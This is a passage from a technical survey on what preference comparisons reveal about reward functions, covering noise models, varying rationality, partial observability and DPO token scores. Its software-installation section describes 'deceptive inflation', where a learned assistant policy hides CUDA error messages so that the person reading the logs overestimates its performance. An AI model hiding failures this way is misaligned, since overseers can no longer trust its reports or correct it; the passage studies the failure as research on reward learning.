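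Their Theorem 1 states what unlimited data determine if two conditions hold. First, the comparisons must connect all the trajectories. Second, people must be connected by shared pairs with unequal returns. If two people both compare win with safe, their log-odds are 3β₁ and 3β₂, and the ratio β₁/β₂ follows even if nobody knows the 3. A chain of such overlaps gives the ratios between everyone's β, apart from people whose β is zero, and leaves one common factor undetermined:

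G′ = aG + b and βₖ′ = βₖ/a, for some a ≠ 0.

With a positive a, this is the ambiguity of a single person with an unknown β. But a may also be negative, which reverses the preferences and the sign of every βₖ. The same answers could then come from people who tend to choose what they want, or from people with the opposite preferences who tend to choose what they don't want. With a = −1, the returns of safe, win, loss and B become −1, −4, 4 and 0. "Risk" still averages 0, but "safe" now earns −1, so the optimal action changes.

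The learner can remove the sign ambiguity by assuming that nobody has a negative β, or that most people have a positive one. Hosseini and colleagues make the second assumption. They normalise the largest βₖ to size 1 and begin training with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so that the first updates follow the majority. The data fit both signs equally well, so the training procedure determines which one is learned. In simulations with three reliable people and one who always leaned the wrong way, this procedure found the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable person and three contrary ones, it never did. When training on the first group began from large random rewards instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs.

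Without overlapping pairs, a learner can even rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one person with β = 2 compares only win with safe, and another with β = 1 compares only safe with loss, giving log-odds of 6 and 5. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 for both infers that win is 6 above safe and loss is 5 below it, so "risk", a fair coin between win and loss, appears 0.5 better than safe on average. It is actually 1 worse. More answers to the same two comparisons would not reveal the error. But if the second person also compared win with safe, their log-odds would be 3 instead of 6, which would show that the two people need different values of β.

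In their experiments with simulated robots, Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated person separate pairs of trajectories. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover this case. They rely on a shared reward model to carry information from one person's trajectories to another's, which may work well but isn't guaranteed to.

### When β differs from pair to pair

If β can vary between pairs, exact choice probabilities reveal only the order of the returns, as an earlier section explained. If people may also lean towards one option by default, the probabilities reveal nothing about the returns. A learner who ignores the variation in β and fits a single value can get even the order wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example, which carries over to three of our trajectories.

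Suppose the person easily sees the difference between safe and B but finds win hard to judge. The log-odds are 0.4 for win over safe, 0.4 for win over B and 2 for safe over B:

| Comparison | Probability of the better trajectory |
|---|---|
| Win over safe | 0.60 |
| Win over B | 0.60 |
| Safe over B | 0.88 |

The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but when each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by the sum of their win rates. Win has 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, and safe has 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28. The learner therefore ranks safe above win, and even unlimited data would only make this incorrect ranking more certain.

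A learner can sometimes detect the problem. If one β applies to every pair, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons add up to zero, because each return is added once and subtracted once. In the original example, the log-odds of win over safe, safe over B, and B over win add up to 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. In the table they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, which a single β cannot produce.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies this test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true, sampling error alone produced 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore probably false for these votes, though the evidence is weaker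 when ties count as half a win. The misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per vote. It may not come from attention, since combining votes from different people on different questions could also produce it.

The test also misses some biases. If people favour each trajectory by a fixed amount unrelated to its value, for instance because it is short, these amounts cancel around every loop just as returns do, and the learned reward will include them.

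Measuring how much β varies requires comparisons whose true differences are known. The same paper analyses 31,854 judgements in which 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. That is a sixfold difference on a simple visual task, so assuming a single β for complicated trajectories seems optimistic.

A single answer in that experiment contained almost no information about the size of the difference, and many answers reveal only its product with β. Response times may provide further evidence of its size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But an inattentive person may also answer quickly, so the learner would need a model of response times too.

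### Choices without noise

In the limit of very large β, the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return, and the choices no longer show how much better it is. In the five-state environment, they reveal only the ranking: win, safe, B, loss. Each of the six rewards can change slightly without affecting this order, so the ranking doesn't determine any of the numbers that noisy choices do.

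Knox and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with an environment much like the example. "Safe" gives 0. "Risk" gives either a prize or −10, each with probability ½. If the prize is 11, "risk" earns 0.5 on average and is the better action. If the prize is 9, it earns −0.5 on average and "safe" is better. Both versions rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10, so noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes can't determine which action is optimal.

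Noisy preferences can distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. At β = 0.1, the person prefers win to safe with probability σ(1.1) ≈ 0.750 if the prize is 11, and σ(0.9) ≈ 0.711 if it is 9. The probability that the person prefers safe to loss, 0.731, is between these two values.

Skalse and colleagues give only bounds for noiseless data, because the exact class depends on the environment. K-initial potential shaping, positive linear scaling and masks of unreachable transitions all preserve the ranking of full trajectories (Theorem 3.11). Other changes may also preserve it, as raising the prize from 4 to 10 does in the five-state environment, even though this makes "risk" optimal.

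For fragments that may begin in any state, Theorem 3.10 shows that positive linear scaling and masks of impossible transitions always preserve the ranking. Apart from such masks, any change that preserves the ranking must keep the rewards of possible transitions in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero, because people can compare single transitions with one another and with the empty fragment, whose return is 0.

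Some environments attain each bound. Suppose an agent stays in one state and has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns the same return as taking the second once, and only scaling preserves this tie. At the other extreme, an agent receives a positive reward on leaving its first state and zero afterwards. Every non-empty fragment from the first state then has the same positive return and all others have return 0, so the positive reward could be any positive number.

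Even without chance, noiseless preferences between fixed-length clips can fail to identify optimal behaviour. For example, an agent might choose between exiting directly for a reward of −10 and taking a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step, without discounting. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If the reward were −6 per step, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. In both cases, a person who compares single transitions without noise prefers a detour step to the direct exit. Knox and colleagues construct similar examples for clips of any fixed length. Full trajectories avoid the problem when the dynamics are deterministic, because the top-ranked trajectory from each starting state is optimal behaviour.

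### Ranking trajectories that cannot happen

A ranking becomes much more informative if it includes impossible trajectories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers rewards that depend on the state and action, and a ranking of every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including those the environment doesn't allow. If γ is at least ½ and two reward functions give the same ranking, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the rewards differ only by k-initial potential shaping and positive linear scaling. The ranking alone therefore determines as much about the reward as noisy choices with an unknown β.

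A short argument shows why. Rescale and shift R so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. If γ is at least ½, some sequence of zeros and ones has any given return between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), much as binary digits can represent any number. Now take a state-action pair with reward x and follow it with zeros for ever. This sequence has return x, so it ties with some sequence of zeros and ones. Any R′ with the same ranking must preserve the tie. If R′ assigns m to the lowest pair and M to the highest, the tie forces

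x′ = m + (M − m)x.

Since x was arbitrary, R′ is the same increasing linear function of R everywhere.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ must be at least ½, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 0.5 and 1. The first step at which two sequences differ then outweighs everything later, because all later rewards together are worth at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 at that step. That first difference decides the ranking, as in alphabetical order, so changing 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the ranking the same. A similar example exists for every γ below ⅓. The limit hardly matters in practice, where γ is usually at least 0.9.

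The requirement to rank impossible sequences matters more. If the environment is a tree, so that no path returns to an earlier state, and people rank only possible trajectories, any increasing transformation of the returns fits their rankings. The five-state environment is one example. Skalse and Abate still consider the full set of sequences, including impossible ones, more relevant, because a reward function built to exploit one environment's structure would generally not produce the same behaviour in another.

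In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) collect preferences between imagined trajectories that may be impossible. They describe each trajectory by the totals of a few features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. They draw these totals at random from plausible ranges, without checking that any policy could produce the combination. When a language model supplies the preferences, they can drop the logistic rule and look for feature weights that satisfy every preference exactly.

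In the coin example, this approach lets the person compare one win and one loss together with two safe payments, a comparison that cannot be made between single trajectories. With the original rewards, the bundles are worth 0 and 2, so the person chooses the safe payments, which shows that "risk" is the worse action. With a prize of 11, a loss of 10 and nothing for "safe", the bundles are worth 1 and 0, so the person chooses the win and the loss. The noise is then unnecessary, as long as the person can judge such bundles and values them by adding up their parts.

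### How much depends on the form of the noise

One objection is that noisy choices reveal more than a ranking only because the model assumes that mistakes follow one particular curve. Skalse and colleagues concede that their results depend very heavily on this assumption. If a person made mistakes in 5% of comparisons regardless of the difference in return, they would choose the better trajectory in any pair 95% of the time, and these frequencies would reveal only the ranking.

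For a fair coin, we can identify the best action with much weaker assumptions than the logistic curve. We need only assume that larger differences lead to fewer mistakes and that the same curve applies to every pair. "Risk" is better than "safe" exactly when win is further above safe than loss is below it, which we can check by seeing whether the person prefers win to safe more often than safe to loss. With a prize of 11, the two frequencies are 0.750 and 0.731, so any such curve gives the right answer.

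When the coin is not fair, the exact shape of the curve can change which action the learner chooses. Suppose "risk" wins 45 with probability 0.2 and loses 10 with probability 0.8, while "safe" gives 0. "Risk" is better because it earns 9 − 8 = 1 on average. At β = 0.1, the person prefers win to safe with probability 0.989 and safe to loss with probability 0.731. A learner that assumes the logistic curve correctly infers that the reward difference between win and safe is 4.5 times the difference between safe and loss. A learner that assumes normally distributed errors, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, infers a ratio of only 3.7 from the same frequencies. Since a loss is four times as likely as a win, "risk" is better only if the ratio exceeds 4. The second learner therefore chooses "safe".

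The remaining comparison could in principle show which curve is right. The logistic model predicts that the person prefers loss to win in 0.41% of cases, and the other model, fitted to the first two frequencies, predicts 0.18%. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of answers. Two curves can fit a realistic data set about equally well and still imply different best actions, especially when rare outcomes with large rewards matter.

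### How much noise is best

Even if the logistic rule holds exactly, a learner with finite data cannot use very small amounts of noise. If a person compares a pair n times and p is the probability of preferring the first trajectory, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

Dividing by β gives the standard error of the difference in return. As p approaches 1, the product p(1 − p) approaches 0 and the error grows very large. The next table shows how many comparisons of win with safe it takes to estimate the prize of 11 with a standard error of 1, roughly what one needs to begin to distinguish it from the break-even value of 10:

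| β | Probability of preferring win to safe | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.527 | about 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.750 | about 530 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | about 280 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.99998 | about 60,000 |

At β = 1, the person prefers safe to win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. In a data set of ordinary size, the person would make no mistakes with either prize, so the learner would find out only the ranking. A person who almost never makes a mistake therefore tells the learner almost as little about the size of the prize as one who chooses almost at random. For any given difference in return, the most informative β is the one at which the person chooses the better trajectory about 92% of the time.

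When choices are very noisy, even learning which of two trajectories is better takes many comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that any method needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) comparisons to tell a difference of δ from a difference of −δ with at most a 5% chance of error. For safe and B in the original example, where δ = 1, the minimum is 324 comparisons at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01.

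Experimenters can choose which pairs of trajectories to compare, but rarely a person's β. When β is high, they can link two very unequal trajectories through one in between, as described earlier, but only if such a trajectory exists. The environment with the prize of 11 has none between safe and win.

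## Computing the equivalence class for a finite or partly observed set of comparisons

The theorems so far cover data sets that contain every pair of trajectories of a given kind. Real data sets contain a finite list of pairs, a case that Skalse and colleagues leave to future work. If we know the choice probability for each pair on the list, we can use linear algebra to find every reward function that fits. The same method works when the person comparing trajectories sees only part of each one, as long as we know what they believe about the rest.

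### Returns as a matrix

Write the rewards of the transitions as a list of numbers, r. Describe each trajectory by a row with one entry per transition, namely the discounted number of times that the transition occurs. A transition that occurred at both the first and the third step would have the entry 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The rows together form a matrix, which Lang and colleagues call Γ. For the five-state environment it has four rows and six columns:

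| Trajectory | A→T | A→W | A→L | B→T | W→T | L→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The returns are Γr. With r = (1, 4, −4, 0, 0, 0) they are 1, 4, −4 and 0, as before. Unreachable transitions would only add columns of zeros to Γ.

Each comparison then restricts r. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent every piece of feedback by the set of reward functions that agree with it, and take the intersection of these sets. Under the logistic rule with a known β, the set for one comparison contains the solutions of one linear equation:

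(row of trajectory 1 − row of trajectory 2) · r = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Stack the row differences into a matrix M. If R fits the data, R′ fits exactly when M(R′ − R) = 0. The equivalence class is therefore R plus the null space of M, which consists of all the vectors that M turns into zeros. Comparing each trajectory with B gives:

| Comparison | A→T | A→W | A→L | B→T | W→T | L→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
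| Safe − B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win − B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss − B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

No row is a combination of the others, so M has rank 3. The remaining three pairs add no information, so they would not raise the rank. With six columns and rank 3, the null space has three dimensions:

| Null direction | A→T | A→W | A→L | B→T | W→T | L→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
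| Potential of 1 at W | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Potential of 1 at L | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Potential of 1 at A and B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A computer can find this space by elimination without knowing anything about potentials, though it may return other combinations of the same three vectors.

The null space also shows which quantities the data determine. A weighted sum of rewards is the same throughout the class exactly when its weights have a dot product of zero with every null direction. The average return of "risk" minus that of "safe" has weights (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.45, 0.45), which meet this condition, so the data determine the difference. They don't determine the reward for landing in W, whose weights have a dot product of 0.9 with the first null direction.

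An algorithm that outputs a single reward function has to pick one member of the class. Suppose it starts with all six rewards at zero and improves the fit by gradient descent. Each gradient step is a combination of the rows of M, so the algorithm ends at the member whose rewards have the smallest sum of squares. Here those rewards are about 0.68, 2.03, −2.39, −0.32, 1.83 and −2.15. They split the prize of 4 almost evenly between landing in W and leaving it, but this split comes from the algorithm rather than from the person's preferences.

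With a finite number of answers per pair, the estimated log-odds are usually slightly inconsistent, so no r solves all the equations. The usual remedy is to choose an r that maximizes the probability of the recorded answers. If such an r exists, the other maximizers differ from it only by vectors in the same null space.

### Missing comparisons

The comparisons form a graph with a point for each trajectory and a line between any two that people compared. Within a connected component, chains of comparisons determine every difference in return. No comparisons link different components, so a separate constant can be added to the returns in each one.

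Suppose people compare win only with loss, and safe only with B. M now has two rows, and its null space gains a fourth direction, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Adding s times this vector to the reward adds s to the returns of both win and loss. The average return of "risk" then rises from 0 to s, so "risk" becomes the better action once s exceeds 1. These comparisons therefore don't determine which action is best, though they would if they linked win, loss and safe and left out only B.

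When the data leave such a question open, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose other evidence puts s between −3 and 3. Then "risk" could be better than "safe" by up to 2, or worse by up to 4. Always choosing "safe" could lose 2 and always choosing "risk" could lose 4, but choosing "risk" with probability ⅓ keeps the expected loss to at most 4/3. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. One comparison between win and safe would reduce it to zero, so it is better to ask for that comparison if possible.

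A disconnected graph doesn't always leave a free constant, because some combinations of returns are impossible for any reward function. Suppose a starting state has two actions, a and b, that lead to the same second state, where actions c and d both end the episode. People compare only the trajectory ac with bd, and ad with bc. The graph has two components. But the returns always satisfy

G(ac) + G(bd) = G(ad) + G(bc),

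since each side contains every action's reward once, with the same discounts. Adding a constant to ac and bd alone would break this equation. With rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 0 for a, b, c and d, the two comparisons give return differences of 3.8 and 0.2. Half their sum is 2, the amount by which a is better than b. Half their difference is 1.8, the discounted amount by which c is better than d.

Hosseini and colleagues require a connected graph because their theorem treats each trajectory's return as a separate unknown. When returns are sums of shared rewards and β is known, the right test is whether M has the same rank as the matrix of all row differences. If it does, the data are as informative as all possible comparisons.

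This makes a big difference in larger environments, such as the 10 × 10 grid described earlier. The agent can move around the grid for any length of time, so there are infinitely many trajectories, and no finite list of comparisons can connect them all. But comparing all of them would determine only 297 numbers, so 297 well-chosen pairs are enough.

### When the person sees only part of what happened

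So far the person has seen every state and action. Lang and colleagues consider someone who sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which trajectory produced it. The beliefs make up a matrix **B** (in bold, to distinguish it from state B), with one row of probabilities for each observation. The person applies the logistic rule to the returns they expect:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = σ(β((**B**G)(o₁) − (**B**G)(o₂))),

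where (**B**G)(o) is the average return under the belief that o produces.

In the five-state environment, suppose that the person sees the agent choose "risk" but not where it lands, and is too optimistic about the coin:

| What the person sees | Safe | Win | Loss | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Risk" in A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A start in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The person values the risky observation at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 2.4 and, with β = 1, prefers it to the safe one with probability σ(1.4) ≈ 0.802. A naive learner that assumes the person saw everything would assign a return of 2.4 to both the win and the loss, and would choose "risk".

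A learner that knows **B** can avoid this mistake, but it still has only one equation for two unknowns (setting the return of B to 0):

0.8 G(win) + 0.2 G(loss) = 2.4.

Returns of 4 and −4 fit the comparisons, and so do returns of 3 and 0. With the first pair, "risk" earns 0 on average and "safe" is better, while with the second, "risk" earns 1.5 on average and is the better action. More comparisons of the same observations cannot determine which action is better.

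Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues describes this ambiguity in general. A return function G̃ gives the same choice probabilities as G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in both the kernel of **B** and the image of Γ. The kernel contains every change in returns that averages to zero under each of the person's possible beliefs. The image contains every set of returns that some reward function can produce. In the example, G′ can be any multiple of the change that adds 1 to win and subtracts 4 from loss.

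The proof again starts by inverting the logistic function, which gives **B**G up to an additive constant. Each row of **B** sums to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to every expected return. Apart from this constant, any change to the returns that preserves the choice probabilities must average to zero under every belief, so it lies in the kernel of **B**. With full observation, **B** is the identity matrix and its kernel contains only zero, so the choice probabilities determine the returns up to an additive constant.

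This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping, which never changes which policy is best. A nonzero G′ changes some returns relative to others, so it can change which policy is best, though it doesn't always. If the person correctly believed the coin was fair, G′ would raise win by as much as it lowered loss, and "risk" would keep its average of 0. That change is an S′-redistribution, which comparisons can no longer detect because the person doesn't see how the coin landed.

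### The software-installation example

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on the card. It can install CUDA normally or with error messages hidden. The person sees only the log:

| What happened | Return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, then stopped | 1 | Drivers |
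| CUDA installed as well | 11 | Drivers and CUDA |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Drivers and an error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Installing normally earns 3.5 on average, and hiding errors earns 3. If the person sees only the message about drivers and thinks a hidden failure is as likely as a deliberate stop, they value that log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. A naive learner therefore values hiding errors at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 and chooses to hide them.

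Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, because the policy scores well by making the person overestimate its reward. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up real reward so that the person underestimates its reward less.

Knowing the person's beliefs does not fully solve the CUDA problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the person's choices determine only an average of the returns for those two cases. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, returns of 21 for success with hidden errors and 1 for ordinary success fit the choices as well as 11 and 11 do, but an assistant trained on the first pair would hide errors.

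In a second task, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal NumPy installation logs only errors, so silence can mean either success or no attempt. A verbose option confirms success, but the person dislikes the long log. Here the choices determine all returns up to a constant, even though one log has two explanations. Episodes have a fixed length and no discounting, and the return of stopping after Python equals

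(Python, then a failed NumPy installation) + (doing nothing) − (a failed NumPy installation without Python).

Each of these three trajectories has its own log, so comparisons determine the return of stopping. The value the person gives to the silent log then determines the return of a silent success. As in the example with actions a, b, c and d, shared rewards provide the missing equation.

The researchers tested both tasks with a simulated person. They gave a naive and an observation-aware learner the exact choice probabilities, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards:

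| Task and chance of success | Belief after a silent log | Naive learner | Observation-aware learner | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Install normally |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs normally | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stops | Installs normally | Install normally |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Installs verbosely | Installs normally | Install normally |

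The observation-aware learner found the best policy in three cases and the naive learner in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the theorem leaves an ambiguity there too. The simulated person followed the model perfectly and the observation-aware learner had the exact **B**, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but gives little evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

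### Errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice, a learner could at best know **B** approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if the true **B** leaves no ambiguity and the error in **B** is small, the error in the learned returns is at most the error in **B**, times the size of the true returns, times a factor that depends on **B** and Γ. The same bound applies to the error in the estimated value of any policy.

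The factor can be large when the observations barely distinguish between trajectories. Suppose the person sees an unreliable sign of how the coin landed, and believes they have won with probability 0.8 after a good sign and 0.2 after a bad one. They value the two signs at 2.4 and −2.4. Dividing the difference, 4.8, by 0.8 − 0.2 gives the true gap of 8 between win and loss. A learner that assumed probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24 would find a gap of 9.2. If the signs were weaker and the true probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, a learner that made the same error of 0.04, assuming 0.51 and 0.49, would find a gap of 40 instead of 8.

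The learner may also not know which sign the person saw. It then has only choice probabilities averaged over the possible signs, and must undo the averaging. This can be impossible even when no two trajectories produce the signs with the same frequencies. Lang and colleagues give an example where three trajectories produce three signs with probabilities (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼) and (⅜, ⅜, ¼). The third set is the average of the first two, so the choices don't determine all the differences in return, even though enough signs from one trajectory would be sufficient to identify it.

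### Beliefs about features

People rarely form probabilities over whole trajectories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works or how long a log is. The return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the person. After each observation, the person has a belief about each feature's strength. If the features are single transitions and their strengths are discounted counts, this model includes the earlier one.

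If any feature values are possible, the ambiguity disappears exactly when the true feature strengths of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the strengths the person perceives in different observations. The person's beliefs may be wrong, as long as the learner knows them and they vary enough.

Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity. In the coin example, suppose the learner knows that win is above B by the same amount, g, that loss is below it. Then 0.8g − 0.2g = 2.4, so g = 4, and "safe" is the better action.

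Most of these results assume that the person reports a numerical value for each observation. An appendix extends them to noisy choices in a special case.

Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a broader model instead of the person's exact features, provided this model can represent every combination of returns and evaluations that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The second requirement is harder for a broader model to meet, because it needs more data to rule out the extra possibilities. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI system, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

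## Comparisons of answers to the same prompt in language-model training

The most common use of Boltzmann comparisons today is in training language models, where raters choose between two answers to the same prompt.

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far with the new token appended. A special end token leads to a terminal state. Rewards are usually not discounted (γ = 1). Potential shaping still telescopes, because every answer ends in a terminal state, where Φ is 0.

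Appending a token has only one possible result, so S′-redistribution and luck have no effect on the comparisons, as in any deterministic environment.

We can turn the five-state environment into a language task by replacing the coin with a second token. After prompt A, the model writes "safe" or "risk", and after "risk" it writes "win" or "lose". The three answers have rewards 1, 4 and −4. Prompt B has only one possible answer, with reward 0.

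### A free constant for every prompt

Let r(x,y) be the reward of answer y to prompt x. If r and r′ give the same choice probabilities for all pairs of answers to the same prompt, inverting the logistic function gives

r′(x,y₁) − r(x,y₁) = r′(x,y₂) − r(x,y₂).

The difference r′ − r is therefore the same for every answer to x, and we can call it f(x). Conversely, adding any f(x) to the rewards changes no probability, because f(x) cancels in every comparison. This is the earlier result for trajectories that share a starting state, with f(x) = −Φ(x).

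The proof needs comparisons that connect all the answers to a prompt, and real data sets contain far too few. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, whereas each model in Chatbot Arena appears in more than 26,000 on average. When each answer appears in only one comparison, the data alone leave a free constant for each compared pair.

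Shared rewards linked separate comparisons in the earlier example with actions a, b, c and d. They cannot do so here, because a state contains all the text so far, so two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again. Instead, the neural network's tendency to give similar texts similar scores links the comparisons and determines which constants f(x) the learner ends up with.

### Training the policy directly

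Developers usually fit a reward model first. They then train the language model to maximise expected reward, minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference model. The best policy for this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Their method, DPO, replaces the reward in the logistic formula with λ log(π/π_ref) and adjusts π until the formula fits the raters' choices. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

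This loses no generality, because every equivalence class contains exactly one reward function of the form λ log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. Subtracting λ log Z(x) from any reward function in the class gives one of this form. If the class contained another, with policy π′, the two would differ by some function f(x) of the prompt alone, so π′ would equal π exp(f(x)/λ). But π and π′ both sum to 1 over all answers, so f(x) = 0.

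For the example, let λ = 1 and suppose that the reference model chooses evenly at each step:

| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Best policy | λ log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | −1.71 |
| A: risk, win | 4 | 0.25 | 0.909 | 1.29 |
| A: risk, lose | −4 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | −6.71 |
| B: only answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences among the answers to A are still 3 and 5. But "safe" now scores below the answer to B, although the true reward of "safe" is higher. A DPO score is relative to λ log Z(x), which reflects how well the reference model could do on that prompt. So we can't compare scores across prompts, even with a perfectly trained DPO model.

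The DPO paper writes β for the penalty weight, here called λ, and uses 0.1 by default. This is not the rater's inverse temperature, which the method implicitly sets to 1. If raters actually have inverse temperature β, the fitted policy satisfies

λ log(π/π_ref) = βr + a constant for each prompt,

so it is the best policy for the true reward with penalty weight λ/β. With β = 2 and λ = 0.1, for instance, the effective weight is 0.05. Raising λ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while more consistent raters push it further away.

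Other penalties select other reward functions from the class. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight α and obtain r = α log π + α log Z(x). Z(x) cancels again, so raters' choices can train the policy without a reference model. With α = 1, that policy writes "safe" 4.7% of the time instead of 9.1%, although the preferences are the same.

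Çağatan and Akgün relate this derivation to a popular method called SimPO. SimPO also divides the log-probability by the answer's length and subtracts a fixed margin from the score difference, but they stress that neither step follows from the derivation. With the margin, the two answers' probabilities of being preferred add up to less than 1, so the formula no longer describes a Boltzmann comparison.

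### What the score of a single token means

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a DPO score splits into one score per token. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this split as a way to assign credit to individual tokens.

The raters' choices alone don't determine how an answer's reward is split among its tokens. Every unfinished answer is a state with its own potential, and comparisons of whole answers don't constrain any of these potentials. For any single answer, we can choose the token rewards arbitrarily and then work backwards from the end to find potentials that produce them. The reward of 4 for "risk, win" could consist of 4 and 0, or of 100 and −96. Conventional training often puts the reward model's whole score on the last token, which gives another reward function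 in the same class.

DPO chooses one particular split. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues show that

λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the highest expected future reward from s, after subtracting the KL penalty. This is potential shaping with Φ = V. A token's score therefore says how much the token changed the answer's prospects, and those prospects depend on the reference model. Suppose that a second reference model writes "win" after "risk" only 1% of the time:

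| Token | Score if the reference writes "win" 50% of the time | Score if it does so 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | −1.71 | 0.50 |
| "risk" | 0.60 | −1.07 |
| "win" after "risk" | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| "lose" after "risk" | −7.31 | −3.43 |

Both columns fit the same raters' preferences perfectly, and in both, "risk, win" scores 3 more than "safe". But "risk" looks like a good token in one column and a bad token in the other. Writing "win" carries a large penalty with the second reference model, so "risk" has worse prospects there.

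Token scores can still be useful as rewards for further training, because shaping leaves the best policy the same as under the original rewards. They are less reliable as evidence of which words the raters disliked.

There is little empirical evidence on token scores. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. Both errors stood out in the token scores, as expected if a false statement worsens a summary's prospects, but this is a single example. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows another pair of answers in which DPO credits tokens less precisely than a variant called DPO-BMC. The variant also separates good answers from bad ones by a larger average margin, 0.74 against 0.54, but that margin compares whole answers and doesn't measure how credit is distributed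 within them.

*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token scores during training and found limited overlap between the highest-scoring fifth of tokens at different stages. For the token weights its method learns, the overlap between an early stage and the end was 33.6%, compared with an average of 20% for two random fifths. Some of this change is ordinary learning, but it makes scores from a half-trained model a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit.

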